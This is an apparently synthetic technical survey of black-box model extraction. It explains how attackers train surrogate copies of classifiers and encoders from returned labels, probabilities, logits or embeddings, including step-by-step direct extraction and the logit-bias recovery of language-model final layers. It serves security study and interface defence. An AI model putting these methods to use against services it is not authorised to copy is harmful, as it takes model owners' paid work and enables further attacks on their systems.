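# Training surrogate models on a victim's embeddings, labels or logits in black-box model extraction

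## Model extraction and the outputs a model can return

Model extraction, or model stealing, is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use it but cannot see inside it. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its parameters on their own servers, and customers pay for each query. This access is called "black-box" because customers see only the inputs and outputs. Researchers call the model under attack the victim (or the target or teacher) and the copy the surrogate (or the stolen, thief or student model).

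To extract a neural network, an attacker usually collects inputs, such as photographs from the internet, sends them to the victim model, and records the output for each one. The attacker then trains a new network on these input-output pairs, using the victim's outputs in place of human labels. The attacker doesn't need the victim's training data or its exact design.

The most obvious motive for extracting a model is to stop paying for queries. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, which gave the problem its present form, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) also pointed to attackers who want to learn about private training data or get past a model that filters spam or malware. These attackers can probe their own copy of the model without limit. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) still describe extraction as a route to further attacks of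 this kind.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Whether a surrogate is a good copy depends on the attacker's motive. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separated two goals that earlier work had often conflated. Task accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the victim, right or wrong. Suppose a victim classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. A surrogate that repeats all 100 of the victim's answers has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while one that classifies every image correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity.

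Someone who wants a free replacement for the service cares about accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack cares about fidelity. An adversarial example, an input with small changes that cause a wrong answer, transfers from surrogate to victim more often when the two models agree closely.

Functional equivalence is a stricter standard than fidelity on a test set, because the copy must give the same output as the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues achieved it for small two-layer networks by calculating the weights directly, and argued that an attacker who only trains on the victim's answers should not expect to. Recovering the victim's exact weights is not a sensible goal, because different weights can produce identical outputs. In a typical network, doubling the weights and offset that feed one neuron and halving the weights that leave it doesn't change the outputs,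 so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all of the victim's training data and its training settings, yet the best copy reached only 93.4% fidelity. Agreement in the low nineties may be close to the most that training can achieve, at least in settings like that one.

### One image, four outputs

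A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned offsets, and applies a fixed non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image.

A ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, takes in a photograph of a heron as a grid of pixel values. Layer by layer, it turns the grid into other arrays of numbers, until a vector of 2,048 numbers remains. This vector is the embedding, which many papers call a representation or feature vector. It contains no class label, but it is useful because a good network gives images with similar content embeddings that lie close together. The part of the network that turns pixels into the embedding is the encoder.

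A classifier needs one more layer, the linear head, to turn the embedding h into a decision. The head computes z = Wh + b, where the matrix W holds one row of 2,048 weights for each class and b holds one offset for each class. The entries of z are the logits, raw scores that can be any real number. With 1,000 classes, the head turns the 2,048 numbers in h into 1,000 logits.

The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities:

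pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose there are three classes, heron, duck and gull, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which extraction papers also call confidence values, posteriors or soft labels. The last step keeps only the name of the most probable class, "heron", which is the hard label.

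The embedding, logits, probabilities and hard label are successive stages of one computation, and the classifier's owner chooses which one to return. Anyone who has W and b can compute the label from the embedding. Recovering an earlier stage from a later one is harder, because later stages carry less information, and the label carries very little.

### Encoders trained without labels

In ordinary supervised training, the encoder and head learn together from images that people have labelled, and the embedding is a by-product of learning one task. In self-supervised pretraining, the developer derives the training signal from the images themselves, without labels, and the encoder is the only product.

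The method that recurs most often in the extraction literature is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. Training proceeds in batches of N images. The procedure makes two augmented views of each image, that is, two copies with random changes such as a crop, a flip or a shift of colour, and so has 2N views in hand. Two views of the same image form a positive pair; views of different images form negative pairs. The encoder computes an embedding for every view, and a small additional network, the projection head, maps each embedding to another vector, v. For a positive pair i and j the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

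ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(vᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(vᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ]

The function sim is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The sum runs over every view in the batch except i, and the temperature τ is a constant that controls how heavily the most similar negatives count. The loss is low when vᵢ is close to its partner and far from everything else. In a batch of 4,096 images, a size SimCLR's developers used, each view has one partner and 8,190 negatives. An encoder that does well on this task has to produce much the same output for a picture of a heron whether it is cropped, mirrored or tinted, and a different output for a picture of a duck.

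After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that the embedding from before the head worked better for later classification than the head's output, by more than 10%. A likely reason is that the loss trains the head's output to leave out whatever the augmentations change, including colour, which a later task may need. The interface therefore never returns the vectors on which the victim's loss was computed, and an attacker who wants to repeat the victim's training procedure lacks the projection head.

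### Why companies sell embeddings

A hospital, a shop and a newspaper archive can all send their images to the same good encoder and train their own small classifiers on the vectors it returns, each with far fewer labelled examples than a full network would need. In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) call this arrangement "encoder as a service" and contrast it with the older kind of service, in which the provider runs a finished classifier and returns its predictions. An encoder provider need not know the customer's task, so the interface has to return the embedding. A label would be useless to a customer whose classes the provider doesn't know.

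Training such an encoder is expensive, which is why companies sell access to encoders and why others try to copy them. OpenAI trained CLIP, an encoder for images and text, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Liu and colleagues put the computation at 432 hours on 592 graphics processors, or about 256,000 processor-hours. Their copy of CLIP's image encoder took 113,000 images and 53.9 hours on one graphics processor of a different type. Classifiers built on the copy reached at least 93% of the accuracy of classifiers built on the original. However, the four test tasks were recognizing handwritten digits, items of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs, which use only a small part of what CLIP can do, so the figure doesn't measure how much of CLIP's overall ability was copied.

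The same authors also copied General Embedding, a commercial encoder from the image-recognition company Clarifai, for $16 in fees. Training and testing their four classifiers through Clarifai's own service would have cost $931.60.

The 2022 attack papers name Clarifai, Cohere and OpenAI as sellers of embeddings, and OpenAI still sells them in 2026. Its developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, lists two text encoders. By default, text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers for each input and text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072, but customers can request shorter vectors. The product page, *text-embedding-3-large*, describes that model as OpenAI's most capable embedding model and suggests it for search, clustering, recommendations, anomaly detection and classification. Most of the controlled extraction experiments instead used image encoders, often small ones that the researchers had trained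 for the purpose. Applying those results to text encoders requires an argument or, preferably, a separate test.

### From copying classifiers to copying encoders

Extraction research began with services that returned predictions. In 2016 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up BigML all sent back precise confidence values along with the label, and Tramèr and colleagues showed how much that gave away. Their simplest case was logistic regression with two classes, where the confidence value is

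1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + β)))

for an input x with d features, d unknown weights w and one unknown offset β. Undo the exponential, and each answer becomes a linear equation in the unknowns. With d + 1 answers the attacker can solve for the entire model, and no training is necessary. On Amazon's service the team extracted a model of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. On BigML they rebuilt a decision tree with 1,150 queries. In both cases the copy matched the original on every input they tested. (The victims were models that the researchers had trained in their own accounts.)

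Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models that returned only the label, which was the obvious remedy. Their copies still matched the victim on more than 99% of the input space for several kinds of model, but required up to 100 times as many queries. This was early evidence that the form of the output affects how many queries are needed to copy a model.

Solving equations does not scale to deep image networks. When Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the 2016 approach on such networks in *Knockoff Nets*, the copies did no better than chance. They instead sent images to the victim, recorded the vector of class probabilities returned for each one, and trained a "knockoff" on the pairs. The attacker did not know the victim's architecture, its training data or what the classes meant. The knockoff was still good when trained on random images from a different source than the victim's training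 data, or when its architecture differed from the victim's. The researchers also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for about 30 dollars. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two extraction procedures, and the other also trains a copy on returned probabilities.

All of this work concerned classifiers. In 2022 three groups, including Liu and colleagues, turned to encoders, and each presented the setting as new. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*, Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) proposed that encoders would be easier to copy than classifiers because a 2,048-number output leaks more information than a short list of scores. They also restated the attacker's goal. An encoder has no accuracy of its own because it doesn't assign classes, so a good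 copy is one whose embeddings support high accuracy on many later tasks. The usual measure is the linear probe, a linear classifier that the evaluator trains on the frozen encoder's outputs.

The third group, Sha, He and colleagues (2022), compared the outputs directly in *Can't Steal?*. Commercial services rarely allow that comparison, because a service that returns labels and one that returns embeddings normally run different models. Sha and colleagues took one encoder, added a linear layer to make a classifier, and let the attacker see either the labels, the probabilities or the embeddings. They also compared two ways of learning from the embeddings. A regression loss trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's embedding of each image separately. A contrastive loss, based on the idea behind SimCLR, pulls the surrogate's embedding towards the victim's embedding of the same image and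 pushes it away from embeddings of other images.

Their design raises a question that anyone judging an interface must answer: which output trains the more useful surrogate, and with which loss, given the same access to a victim and the same query budget? The answer depends largely on what "useful" means. A surrogate trained on a bird classifier's labels learns the same list of birds, which may be all that a rival bird-identification service needs. A surrogate trained on embeddings is meant for tasks not yet chosen, so its usefulness can be judged only by trying it on those tasks.

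## What labels, logits and embeddings each reveal, and how a surrogate learns from labels and logits

The head is a single linear step, z = Wh + b, so we can use linear algebra to work out exactly what the logits z retain of the embedding h. The matrix W has K rows and d columns, where K is the number of classes and d is the length of h.

### What each step removes

A toy classifier has two classes and embeddings of three numbers, and its two logits are the first two entries of the embedding. The embeddings (4, 1, 7) and (4, 1, −2) then both give the logits (4, 1). The third entry has no effect on the output, so nobody who sees only the logits can work it out.

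A real head mixes all the entries together, but it loses information in the same way whenever K is smaller than d. Some non-zero vectors n satisfy Wn = 0; together with zero they form the null space of W. Adding one of them to the embedding leaves the logits unchanged:

W(h + n) + b = Wh + Wn + b = Wh + b

A K × d matrix has rank at most K, so its null space has at least d − K dimensions. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048-number embeddings and 1,000 classes, the embedding can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing the logits. With a head for ten bird species, there are at least 2,038 such directions.

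Extra queries don't reveal the embedding's component in the null space, because two victims whose embeddings differ only there return the same logits for every possible image. The information in that component depends on the victim. In a bird classifier, it might include the weather or the time of day, which don't determine the species but could matter to a customer with a different task.

Softmax removes one more direction, because adding the same constant to every logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. For example, the logits (2, 1, 0) and (102, 101, 100) both give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attacker can use the probabilities to recover the differences between logits, because log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ, but not their common level. The probabilities therefore contain only K − 1 free numbers, and at least d − K + 1 directions of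 the embedding have no effect on them.

A hard label gives only the class with the largest logit. With K classes, each label carries at most log₂ K bits, or 3.32 bits for ten classes, and it reaches that limit only if the victim returns all the classes equally often.

### Counting what 9,000 queries return

Suppose a victim has 512-number embeddings and ten classes, and an attacker sends it 9,000 images.

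| Output | One answer | 9,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 512 numbers | 4,608,000 numbers |
| Logits | 10 numbers | 90,000 numbers |
| Probabilities | 9 free numbers | 81,000 free numbers |
| Hard label | at most 3.32 bits | about 30,000 bits |

At 32 bits per number, the embeddings take up about 147 million bits, roughly 5,000 times as many as the labels. This ratio greatly overstates how much more a surrogate can learn from the embeddings.

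An embedding can hold less information than its length suggests, because its entries are not independent. If two entries always rise and fall together, the second adds nothing. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found that embeddings from the language model GPT-2 Small have 768 entries but effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. The difference is small, but their method detects only linear dependence. Points along a coiled spring span three dimensions linearly, even though one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate each point. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) makes the same point about language models that contain a narrow non-linear layer, where the linear count overstates how many dimensions of content there are.

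The count also gives equal weight to useful and useless information. An embedding may vary slightly with a photograph's exact crop or camera noise, and the last digits of each entry may be mostly rounding error. Few later tasks need these details. A label contains very little information, but nearly all of it is relevant to the victim's own task.

Labels become less informative as training proceeds. Once a ten-class surrogate can predict 90% of the victim's labels, each further label gives it at most about 0.8 bits of new information. The table gives only an upper limit on how much a surrogate could learn from each output, so experiments are needed to measure how much better the resulting surrogates perform.

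### When there are more classes than dimensions

The null-space argument depends on K being smaller than d, but in language models K is larger. At each step, a language model assigns a score, or logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The versions of Meta's LLaMA that Carlini and colleagues describe have 32,000 tokens and embeddings of between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers. K is also larger than d in some image classifiers, such as a ResNet-18 with 1,000 classes and 512-number embeddings.

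If K is at least d and the columns of W are linearly independent (W has "full column rank"), the null space contains only zero and the logits determine the embedding completely. Someone who knows W and b can compute it:

h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(z − b)

An attacker normally doesn't know W. However, if b is zero, as in the models that Carlini and colleagues studied, all the logit vectors lie in a d-dimensional subspace of the K-dimensional output space. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, finds that subspace from a little more than d answers and gives each answer d coordinates within it. Those coordinates equal Ah, where A is some invertible d × d matrix that the attacker can't identify. The attacker thus has every embedding up to an unknown linear map. (If b is not zero, subtracting one answer from all the others removes it.)

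For a linear probe, the unknown map costs nothing. A probe on the original embeddings computes class scores Ph + c, with weights P and offsets c. On the transformed embeddings h′ = Ah, a probe with weights PA⁻¹ computes

PA⁻¹h′ + c = PA⁻¹Ah + c = Ph + c

A probe on h′ can therefore match the scores of any probe on h, and the lowest training loss it can reach is the same.

The equality is exact only for a probe trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, and PA⁻¹ can have much larger weights than P. If A is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects the embeddings, this sum doesn't change and a penalised probe performs equally well too. With fewer training examples than dimensions, many probes fit the data equally well, and which one training finds may depend on A even without a penalty. It therefore helps to narrow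 A from any invertible matrix to an orthogonal one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* recounts that Carlini and colleagues could do this because the model's final normalisation step places all the embeddings on a sphere, but in 2024 they had an efficient algorithm only for recovery up to any invertible matrix.

### What researchers recovered from commercial language models

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on open models first. For Pythia 1.4B, whose embeddings have 2,048 entries, the number of independent directions in the answers grew with each query and then stopped at 2,048. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last-layer matrix, up to the unknown linear map, of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the embedding size of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

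No commercial service was known to return the full list of logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, which together let customers recover the rest. The bias mattered more than the probabilities, because tests on an interface that returned only the chosen token still recovered logits to about 18 bits of precision, at 3.7 queries per logit. A hard label gives at most log₂ K bits per query, but a customer who can change the scores can query the same input many times and get different answers.

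Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently reached the same result. They proved that log probabilities, after subtracting their mean, are confined to a d-dimensional space, as logits are. From nearly 6,000 complete outputs of gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimated an embedding size between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true value was 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the estimate. The guess is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI withheld the actual figure.

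Both studies recovered a property of one layer, not a working copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, and Finlayson and colleagues doubted that knowing the embedding size would help a competitor improve its own model. An attacker who wanted the encoder would still have to train a surrogate to predict the recovered coordinates.

The earlier *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) worked in the opposite direction. It considered a company that adds a private classification head to a public text encoder, such as Google's BERT. The attacker can compute h for any sentence with the public encoder and get z from the service, so only W and b are unknown. Each query gives K linear equations, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough in theory, and a least-squares fit over somewhat more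 of them handles rounding errors. If the service returns log-probabilities, the attacker recovers the head except for a shift that affects every class equally and so never changes a prediction.

When the company had left BERT's weights unchanged, the copy agreed with the victim on every test input. On a task with two classes, this took about as many queries as the embedding has dimensions (768 for the larger BERT model tested), and a task with three classes took twice as many. With so few classes, the logits reveal almost nothing about the embedding, but anyone who already has the embedding can still work out the head from them. The method worked much less well when the company had also retrained the encoder. On the two-class task, agreement was then 10% below that of a surrogate trained on the victim's answers, although the method needed only 1,821 queries and the surrogate needed 67,349.

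OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the problem. It is less clear whether services still return useful scores in 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Caliber* that commercial language models expose log-probabilities for the top few tokens. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* that the attacker gets text and no token probabilities. Both are premises of experiments, not findings from a market survey, so anyone judging a particular service has to check what it returns. A service that returns only text in effect returns one hard label per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each label carries at most 16.6 bits.

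### Losses for labels, probabilities and logits

Like its victim, a surrogate for a classifier computes its own embedding u, logits s = Vu + a and probabilities q. The loss defines what counts as a close match to the victim's answers.

For hard labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log q_y, where y is the class the victim returned and q_y is the surrogate's probability for that class. The loss falls towards zero as q_y approaches 1.

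For probabilities the usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the victim's probabilities p and the surrogate's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If p is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, it reduces to the cross-entropy above, so training on a hard label is the same as training on an answer in which the victim appears completely certain.

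Under either loss, each training step changes surrogate logit i in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, the target probability minus the surrogate's. Suppose the surrogate gives heron, duck and gull probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the hard label "heron", the changes are proportional to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, and later steps keep raising the heron logit while its probability is below 1. If the victim instead returns probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the changes are proportional to +0.17, −0.06 and −0.11. They stop once the surrogate's probabilities match the victim's, including 0.24 for duck, the second most likely answer.

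Modern networks are often so confident that this extra detail nearly vanishes. Logits of 10, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.00005, and a surrogate learns little more from them than from the label. In distillation, where one network is trained on another's outputs, the standard remedy is to divide both networks' logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. With T = 5, the same logits give 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10.

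Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* that an attacker can apply a temperature T to the victim's outputs using only its probabilities. They write that researchers had neglected temperature in extraction because it seemed to require logits. The logarithm of each probability equals the logit minus a constant shared by all the classes, so an attacker can take logarithms, divide by T and apply softmax again. The shared constant cancels, and the result is exactly what the victim would have produced at that temperature. The calculation depends on how many digits the service returns, because a probability that it rounds to zero has no logarithm.

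Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their victim, a ResNet-18, had 94.97% accuracy. With 50,000 queries, a surrogate trained as in Knockoff Nets reached 91.56%, and a version that apparently differed only in using a temperature of 100 reached 94.11%. With a larger victim, a ResNet-34, the two surrogates reached 91.28% and 94.48%.

At a temperature of 100, the KL loss behaves much like a squared-error loss on the logits, Σᵢ (zᵢ − sᵢ)². When T is large compared with the logits, exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. If one first subtracts the mean from each set of logits, the negative gradient of the KL loss with respect to surrogate logit sᵢ is approximately (zᵢ − sᵢ)/(KT²), which matches that of the squared-error loss apart from a constant factor.

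If the service returns logits, an attacker can use squared error directly, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did when they fitted the head by least squares. Squared error weights every class equally, whereas KL at T = 1 barely depends on how the victim ranks the classes to which it assigns very low probability. Absolute error, Σᵢ |zᵢ − sᵢ|, also weights the classes equally, but a few badly fitted inputs influence it less because the errors aren't squared. If the service returns only probabilities, the attacker can use either loss after taking logarithms and subtracting the mean from both the victim's and the surrogate's values.

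### Do scores train a better surrogate than labels?

Wang and colleagues' surrogates learned about as well from hard labels as from scores, even though the confidence information in scores should help. Their figures therefore don't support their claim that scores make training far more sample-efficient. The victim, a ResNet-110 with 64.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), answered queries about 25,000 images from the same source as its training data. Without the defence they were studying, which adds noise to scores, surrogates trained on the victim's scores reached between 59.7% and 61.0% accuracy in one set of runs and 60.5% in another. Wang and colleagues also report 60.5% for hard labels.

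The match between the two results, to a tenth of a point, is weak evidence that scores add nothing, because it could be a coincidence or the same baseline quoted twice. If the match is genuine, a likely explanation is that 25,000 images of the right kind are enough for the surrogate to learn most of the victim's behavior, and scores would matter more with a smaller budget. The result from Zhu and colleagues also suggests that the benefit of scores depends on how the attacker uses them. In their experiment, using probabilities at the ordinary temperature gave about three points less accuracy than was achievable.

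Both experiments measure accuracy on the victim's task. Two surrogates can classify CIFAR-100 images equally well yet have encoders that differ greatly in how useful they are for other tasks.

### What the surrogate's encoder learns

Reusing such a surrogate for a new task means removing its head, freezing the remaining weights and training a linear probe on u, the output of its penultimate layer. No loss in this family compares u with the victim's embedding, so the encoder learns only what it needs to produce the right scores.

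Under cross-entropy or KL, each training step pushes an image's embedding in the direction Vᵀ(p − q). This is a combination of the rows of V whose weights sum to zero, so at any moment the possible pushes span at most K − 1 dimensions. With ten classes and a 512-number embedding, that is nine dimensions out of 512. The embedding still changes in the other dimensions, because all the images share the encoder's weights and V itself changes during training, but the victim's answers provide no target for those changes.

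Two photographs of herons have the same target under hard labels, even if one bird is wading and the other is flying, so the loss doesn't require the surrogate to distinguish them. If the victim returns probabilities or logits and gives one photograph a higher score for "duck", the targets differ and the surrogate has to reproduce that difference.

Suppose that training succeeds perfectly, and the surrogate's logits equal the victim's on every input: Vu + a = Wh + b. If K is at least d and W has full column rank, one can solve for the victim's embedding:

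h = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(Vu + a − b)

The victim's embedding h is then a linear function of the surrogate's embedding u, plus a constant. A linear probe on u can therefore match any linear probe on h, even if the two embeddings have different lengths. If a surrogate reproduces the scores of a large-vocabulary model exactly, the model's final embeddings can be recovered exactly from the surrogate's. If K is smaller than d, the same equation determines only Wh, the K combinations of the embedding that the head uses. A surrogate can then match every logit while the rest of its embedding is unrelated to the victim's.

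To tell herons from ducks, a network has to detect edges, textures and shapes, which also help with other tasks. A surrogate trained on labels can have a good general encoder, but that quality comes from the variety of the query images, the general usefulness of the victim's task and any pretraining the attacker began with, not from copying the victim's embedding.

### The victim as a labelling service

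An attacker who receives only labels gains little over paying someone to label the images. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues from this that researchers have exaggerated the threat from extraction.

The model's owner pays to collect and label images, while the attacker pays to collect images and query the victim. Extraction makes sense only if the attacker spends less. Labelling all 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 through Amazon would cost $2,400, at 4 cents each. One well-known attack generates artificial images and needs 20 million queries, so it saves money only if the service charges less than $0.00012 per answer. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to 80 cents per answer and spend no more than $2,400. But labelling those 3,000 images through Amazon would cost only $120, so querying the victim is the better choice only if it charges less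 than 4 cents per answer.

The cost comparison matters because extraction depends on suitable images. Shafran and colleagues illustrate this with a victim whose decision boundary is a straight line, y = αx. Two queries anywhere along the line determine α, even if they are far from the region customers care about. If the boundary bends outside that region, distant queries reveal less, and an attacker who doesn't know where the region lies has to learn the bends as well. With two bends on each side, the attacker must find nine parameters, which takes at least ten queries.

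To test the idea on real networks, they built hybrid victims. A hybrid returned the original model's answer when that model was confident about an input, and otherwise returned the answer of a second model with different boundaries. The attacker then learned little about the original model from queries unlike its training data, and success depended on how many in-distribution images (images like the victim's training data) the attacker already had. Even with ordinary victims, adding unrelated images to in-distribution ones made only a minor difference. The attacker received full probability vectors in these experiments, so the conclusion should hold at least as strongly for hard labels, which contain less information.

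Zhu and colleagues, writing partly in reply, used 100,000 public photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and favoured categories whose names were close in meaning to the victim's classes. Their surrogate reached 94.37% on CIFAR-10, within one percentage point of the victim's accuracy, whereas the attack with 20 million artificial images reached 40.61%. This shows that an attacker doesn't need images from the victim's own source. It weakens the wider argument less, because ImageNet, like CIFAR-10, has many pictures of dogs, trucks and ships. An attacker who wants to copy a classifier of rare skin diseases has no such collection to use.

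The cost argument also has limits, which its authors partly acknowledge. It addresses accuracy but not fidelity, and someone preparing adversarial examples needs a surrogate that reproduces the victim's mistakes, which a labelling firm can't supply. Its prices are for labels that anyone can provide, and experts such as radiologists would charge more than 4 cents a label. Most importantly for comparing outputs, the argument doesn't apply to embeddings, because human annotators can label a photograph "heron" but can't produce the 2,048 numbers that a particular encoder would assign to it.

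### Surrogates that start from a public encoder

Attackers today rarely need to train an encoder from scratch, because companies and universities have published large pretrained networks, known as foundation models, that both the victim's owner and the attacker can build on. In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj, Varma and Arora (2024) studied how this affects extraction when the victim returns only hard labels.

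The victims were built from seven public networks, four ResNets and three Vision Transformers (ViTs). ViTs are a newer design, and these three had been trained on a larger image collection than the ResNets. In the main experiment, the owner kept the public encoder and trained only a new head. The attacker sent 5,000 ImageNet photographs to the victim and trained a new head on ViT-L/16, the largest of the seven networks.

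On CIFAR-10, the surrogate agreed with a ViT-L/16 victim on 94.28% of test images, but with a ResNet-18 victim on only 73.20%. The figures were 60.52% and 40.22% on Indoor-67, a set of indoor scenes, and 62.94% and 46.23% on Caltech-256, a set of object images. Raj and colleagues conclude that victims built on foundation models are easier to steal. They suggest this is because a strong encoder does nearly all the processing needed for classification, leaving only a simple head to copy. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues analysed a similar situation, but with logits instead of labels.

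The difference depends heavily on how the owner trained the victim. When the owner retrained all the layers, the surrogate's agreement with the victim on CIFAR-10 was 90.89% for ResNet-18 and 91.06% for ViT-B/16, a medium-sized ViT. On Caltech-256, a large ResNet was easier to copy than ViT-B/16, with agreement of 61.67% compared with 56.98%. The ResNet-18 victim with only a new head was also a poor classifier, with 80.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so part of the original gap may arise because a strong surrogate doesn't reproduce a weak victim's many errors.

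The surrogate of that weak victim had 82.97% accuracy, higher than the victim's own. With a ResNet-34 victim, the surrogate reached 88.92%, against the victim's 81.96%. The extra accuracy can't have come from the victim's labels alone, and the obvious source is the public encoder. The extraction succeeded by the standard of agreement, but it transferred nothing to the encoder, because the attacker trained only the head. A linear probe on this surrogate's embeddings would therefore measure the quality of ViT-L/16 and give the same result whichever victim, if any, had answered the queries.

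Measuring what a victim contributed therefore requires knowing how well the surrogate would have done without it. Wang and colleagues report this baseline for three small public language models, which they trained on the answer scores that a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to 12,042 multiple-choice questions. Before seeing any of the victim's answers, the largest of the three already scored 64.2% on held-out questions. Extraction added 3.6 points, bringing it to 67.8%, close to the victim's 72.0%. The smallest model gained the most, rising from 44.1% to 51.1%, though it remained the weakest of the three.

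## Training a surrogate by regression onto embeddings

When a service returns embeddings, an attacker can use them as training targets for the surrogate's encoder. The surrogate needs no classification head, because its output and its target are both embeddings. Dziedzic and colleagues call this direct extraction.

### Direct extraction step by step

The attacker starts with a new network, preferably similar in design to the victim. For each batch of query images x, the attacker then:

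1. sends the images to the victim and stores the embeddings h(x) that come back;
2. runs the images through the surrogate to get its own embeddings u(x);
3. computes a loss that measures how far u(x) is from h(x);
4. changes the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the published algorithm, the attacker may augment the image separately for the victim and for the surrogate. Each new augmented version sent to the victim is another query. An attacker who sends every image once, without augmentation, can reuse the stored embeddings for any number of epochs (passes through the query set), so N images require only N queries.

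With a squared-error loss, each gradient step changes the weights in proportion to −Jᵀ(u − h), where u is the surrogate's output, h is the victim's embedding, and J holds the derivatives of u with respect to the surrogate's weights. The error u − h can vary in all d dimensions of the embedding, compared with at most K − 1 dimensions at any moment when training on labels.

Dziedzic and colleagues tried this on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, using 9,000 queries and squared error. Linear probes on the surrogate scored 75.5% on CIFAR-10 (79.0% for the victim), 64.8% on STL-10, another set of object photographs (67.9%), and 58.8% on SVHN, a set of house numbers (65.1%). The queries came from CIFAR-10's test set, so the surrogate had trained, without labels, on most of the images used to compute its CIFAR-10 score.

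The same team did not need the victim's missing projection head to train a surrogate. Their best direct extraction, which used a contrastive loss, reached 76.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.9% when they first tried to rebuild the head and then trained the surrogate through it.

### Mean squared error and cosine distance

The two usual regression losses are mean squared error (MSE) and cosine distance:

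MSE(u, h) = (1/d) Σᵢ (uᵢ − hᵢ)²

cosine distance(u, h) = 1 − (u·h) / (‖u‖ ‖h‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of the vector u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. MSE depends on both the lengths and the directions of the embeddings, while cosine distance depends only on their directions.

Suppose the victim returns (3, 4). A surrogate output of (6, 8) points in the same direction but is twice as long, so its cosine distance is 0 but its MSE is (9 + 16)/2 = 12.5. An output of (4, 3) has the right length but a slightly wrong direction, so its cosine distance is 0.04 and its MSE is 1. The better copy is therefore (4, 3) by MSE but (6, 8) by cosine distance.

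Cosine distance ignores embedding length, which matters if a later task depends on it. If a victim's embeddings of blurred and sharp photographs pointed in the same direction but were shorter for the blurred ones, a customer could detect blur from length, but cosine distance wouldn't train the surrogate to reproduce the difference. Many class decisions stay the same when length changes. A linear probe computes the scores Ph + c from an embedding h. If the offsets c are zero, doubling h doubles every score and leaves the top class unchanged, but with non-zero offsets the top class can change.

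If the service scales every embedding to length 1, the lengths carry no information. When the surrogate's outputs are scaled the same way, ‖u − h‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, h), so MSE is cosine distance multiplied by 2/d. A tester can check whether a service normalizes its embeddings by computing the lengths of a few returned vectors.

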